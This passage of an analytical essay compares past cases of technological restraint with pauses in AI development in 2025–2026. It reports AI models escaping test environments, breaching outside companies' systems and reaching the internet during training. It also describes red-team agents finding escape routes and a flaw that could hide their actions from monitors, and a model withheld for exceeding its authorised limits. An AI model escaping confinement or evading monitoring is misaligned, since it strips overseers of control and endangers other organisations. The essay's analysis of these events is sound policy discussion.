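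Karpf explains this by describing what a rogue laboratory would have had to do. A university team would have had to lie to the board that reviews its experiments and falsify its annual reports, and every member would have risked being fired. Dolly took 277 attempts, so they would have taken that risk for a procedure that nearly always failed. Private investors rarely pay for science that uncertain. Governments did not have to catch every rogue scientist, because they had removed the main source of money and ordinary university rules also did much to discourage the work.

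Human cloning may have been too difficult, or too few people may have wanted it. Difficulty became a weaker explanation in 2018, when Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned two monkeys by the method that produced Dolly. Weak demand probably explains a good deal, because a clone gives its maker no military advantage and very little to sell.

Demand affects whether a ban holds. Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018) raises an objection similar to Vinge's, that one willing country is enough to defeat a ban. No country has done this for human cloning, but the objection is about useful technologies, and advanced AI would be far more useful to a government or company than a cloned baby.

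Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, since cheap electricity is useful to everyone. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives it as an example of regulation stopping one industry while the rest of society moves on. It says the United States built no new nuclear plants from 1978 until 2023, which exaggerates a little because reactors approved earlier kept opening. American regulation held back a useful technology for decades, but only in the United States, since France built dozens of reactors in the same period and China built many later.

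### Genetic engineering and germ weapons

Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares the March 2023 letter, whose signers asked for a six-month AI pause, with a letter that biologists published in 1974. The biologists had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and they asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. Their colleagues held off for about seven months, until a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California.

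The conference let the work continue under strict conditions. According to Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us*, dangerous experiments required airlocks, special ventilation and microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. These conditions helped form the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. Researchers still need a safety committee's approval for many such experiments. The pause changed the safeguards, but genetic engineering still went ahead and became an industry.

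No leading AI laboratory paused in response to the 2023 letter. The biologists had called for a halt to their own work, and many of them depended on the same government agency for money. The AI laboratories were competing for customers, and most of the people asking them to stop worked elsewhere.

Restraint failed with biological weapons. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning them, but it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. The Soviet Union complied far better with a missile treaty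 that provided for inspections.

Four or five cases can't establish how often restraint works. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) surveys a wider range of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many people at the time thought they were inevitable. A longer version, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, argues that such cases are probably more common than they seem, because technologies nobody deployed are hard to study. That also makes it easy to misread why people gave up a technology. The survey therefore supports only slightly more optimism about restraint, and the longer version warns that these cases don't show that restraining AGI would be easy or wise.

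### Decisions about AI since October 2025

The table lists the main decisions about advanced AI from October 2025 to the autumn of 2026.

| Decision | What prompted or preceded it | How long it lasted | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: public figures call for a ban on developing superintelligence | fear that people would lose control of it | no time limit, but no legal force | wording |
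| February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate | competition | no end date | a safeguard, which became weaker |
| Summer 2026: OpenAI pauses some training | its models broke into other companies' systems, and a coming model seemed dangerously good at hacking | two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | pace, by weeks, and safeguards |
| Summer 2026: Anthropic pauses some tests and training | its models had breached three organisations during tests | several weeks | pace of some work, and safeguards |
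| 12 September: Amodei proposes pacing AI development | his view that AI had begun to speed up AI research | no end date | a promise of outside evaluators |
| 20 September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | a model in training reached the internet | 11 days | pace, by days, and safeguards |
| 25 September: the United States and China announce a dialogue | a summit between their presidents | continuing in November | wording, and a planned channel for warnings |
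| 28 September: news breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | the model failed to stay reliably within its limits in internal tests | the company gave up the planned October release | the release of one model |
| 29 September: six companies sign a White House accord | months of incidents and calls for caution | no end date, but voluntary | promised safeguards |

The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, published the October 2025 statement. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. These two conditions are close to Lovely's. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, signed it. Neither this statement nor a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier" has legal force, so their effect depends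 on whether companies or governments act on them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's dangers. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge to pause and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No accident forced this decision, which is the clearest move away from restraint in the table. Vinge's argument about competition predicts this kind of retreat.

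### The pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Early tests also suggested that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting those rules.

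The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. During those two weeks, staff attacked their own research systems to find weaknesses and expanded monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI later said it had restarted the large run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

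OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company has an interest in saying so, because this makes its caution look serious. Still, it put its largest planned run on hold, a sacrifice that a company with no concern about safety would have avoided.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, reporting that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

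OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. The company stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them internally with tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out of their confined environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker assurance than finding no route at all.

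OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report from 23 October, says the company had tightened security and barred internet access. One of the security flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so fixing it also made other people's systems safer.

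The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public therefore has good evidence that OpenAI found and repaired some flaws, but only the company's word that the repairs were sufficient.

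Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Unlike a pause in training, which postpones a model that doesn't exist yet, this decision withheld a finished model because of a test result, before customers had used it.

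### Pledges and talks

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps need agreement from competitors, which the race makes difficult. Within days, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons.

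The White House accord of 29 September addresses some of the same issues. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. President Trump called it "morally binding" and promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. An outside auditor could still matter if the companies let it publish unwelcome findings, but the accord doesn't limit how fast or how far they may develop AI.

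The accord's full title refers to "Super Intelligence", and the American government now uses the phrase in diplomacy. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to call AI "Super Intelligence". But The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributes the announcement of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to the American side, and China's statement called it an AI dialogue.

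American officials now use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, including systems already on sale, although nobody has built a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Their use of the term is therefore poor evidence that they expect a Singularity, and a "super intelligence" agreement may contain nothing about machines that exceed human intelligence.

The dialogue has some practical content. When the summit ended, the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump and Xi were to continue the talks in Shenzhen the following week, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent expected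 the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

A warning channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline made accidental war less likely but did not remove any missiles. That took a treaty in 1987, which required inspections. Bessent's list included nothing comparable to that treaty, such as a limit on training or a right to inspect the other country's data centres.

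### A delay or a change of direction

On one reading, the events of 2026 refute the claim that competition leaves AI companies no choice but to continue. OpenAI halted training twice, knowing that rivals could use the time to catch up, and gave up a planned release. Anthropic also stopped some of its work. The pauses led to improvements, since engineers used the time to find vulnerabilities that the models could have exploited.

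On the other reading, the companies stopped only long enough to repair their safeguards, then continued towards the same goal. Three of the four interruptions to training or release followed actual escapes or break-ins. Each company decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Meanwhile, the only standing promise to pause disappeared, and the American president, who could have made a pause compulsory, refused to slow anything down.

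If a capability doubles every four months and a company stops all work on it for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, the capability ends up about 13 per cent below where it would have been, then follows the same curve 25 days late. OpenAI's true delay is uncertain, because some training continued in August while the largest run waited longer. But on any plausible figure, the company reaches the same point within weeks of its original date. Cloning research was set back further, because scientists moved to other work when it lost its funding.

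Both readings can be true because they answer different questions. The pauses are good evidence that companies can choose to stop and that stopping can improve safeguards, but almost no evidence that anyone has chosen a different long-term goal for AI development. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of such a choice, but it is one model, and the company that made it went on training others.

The hopeful reading could become stronger if a company stops because of a test result before anything escapes, and stays stopped while a competitor pulls ahead, or if OpenAI keeps GPT-6.1 Astra off the market until outside evaluators confirm that it stays within its limits. It would also help if the evaluators whom Amodei and Altman promised could delay a training run, not just observe it, or if the United States and China let inspectors check an agreed limit.

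The pessimistic reading would gain support if each new escape led to another pause of a week or two, with the company again judging its own repairs. It would gain more if OpenAI released the shelved model under a new name with the same faults, or if the White House accord's auditors never published an objection. The clearest evidence would be a company abandoning a pause because a rival had refused to join it.
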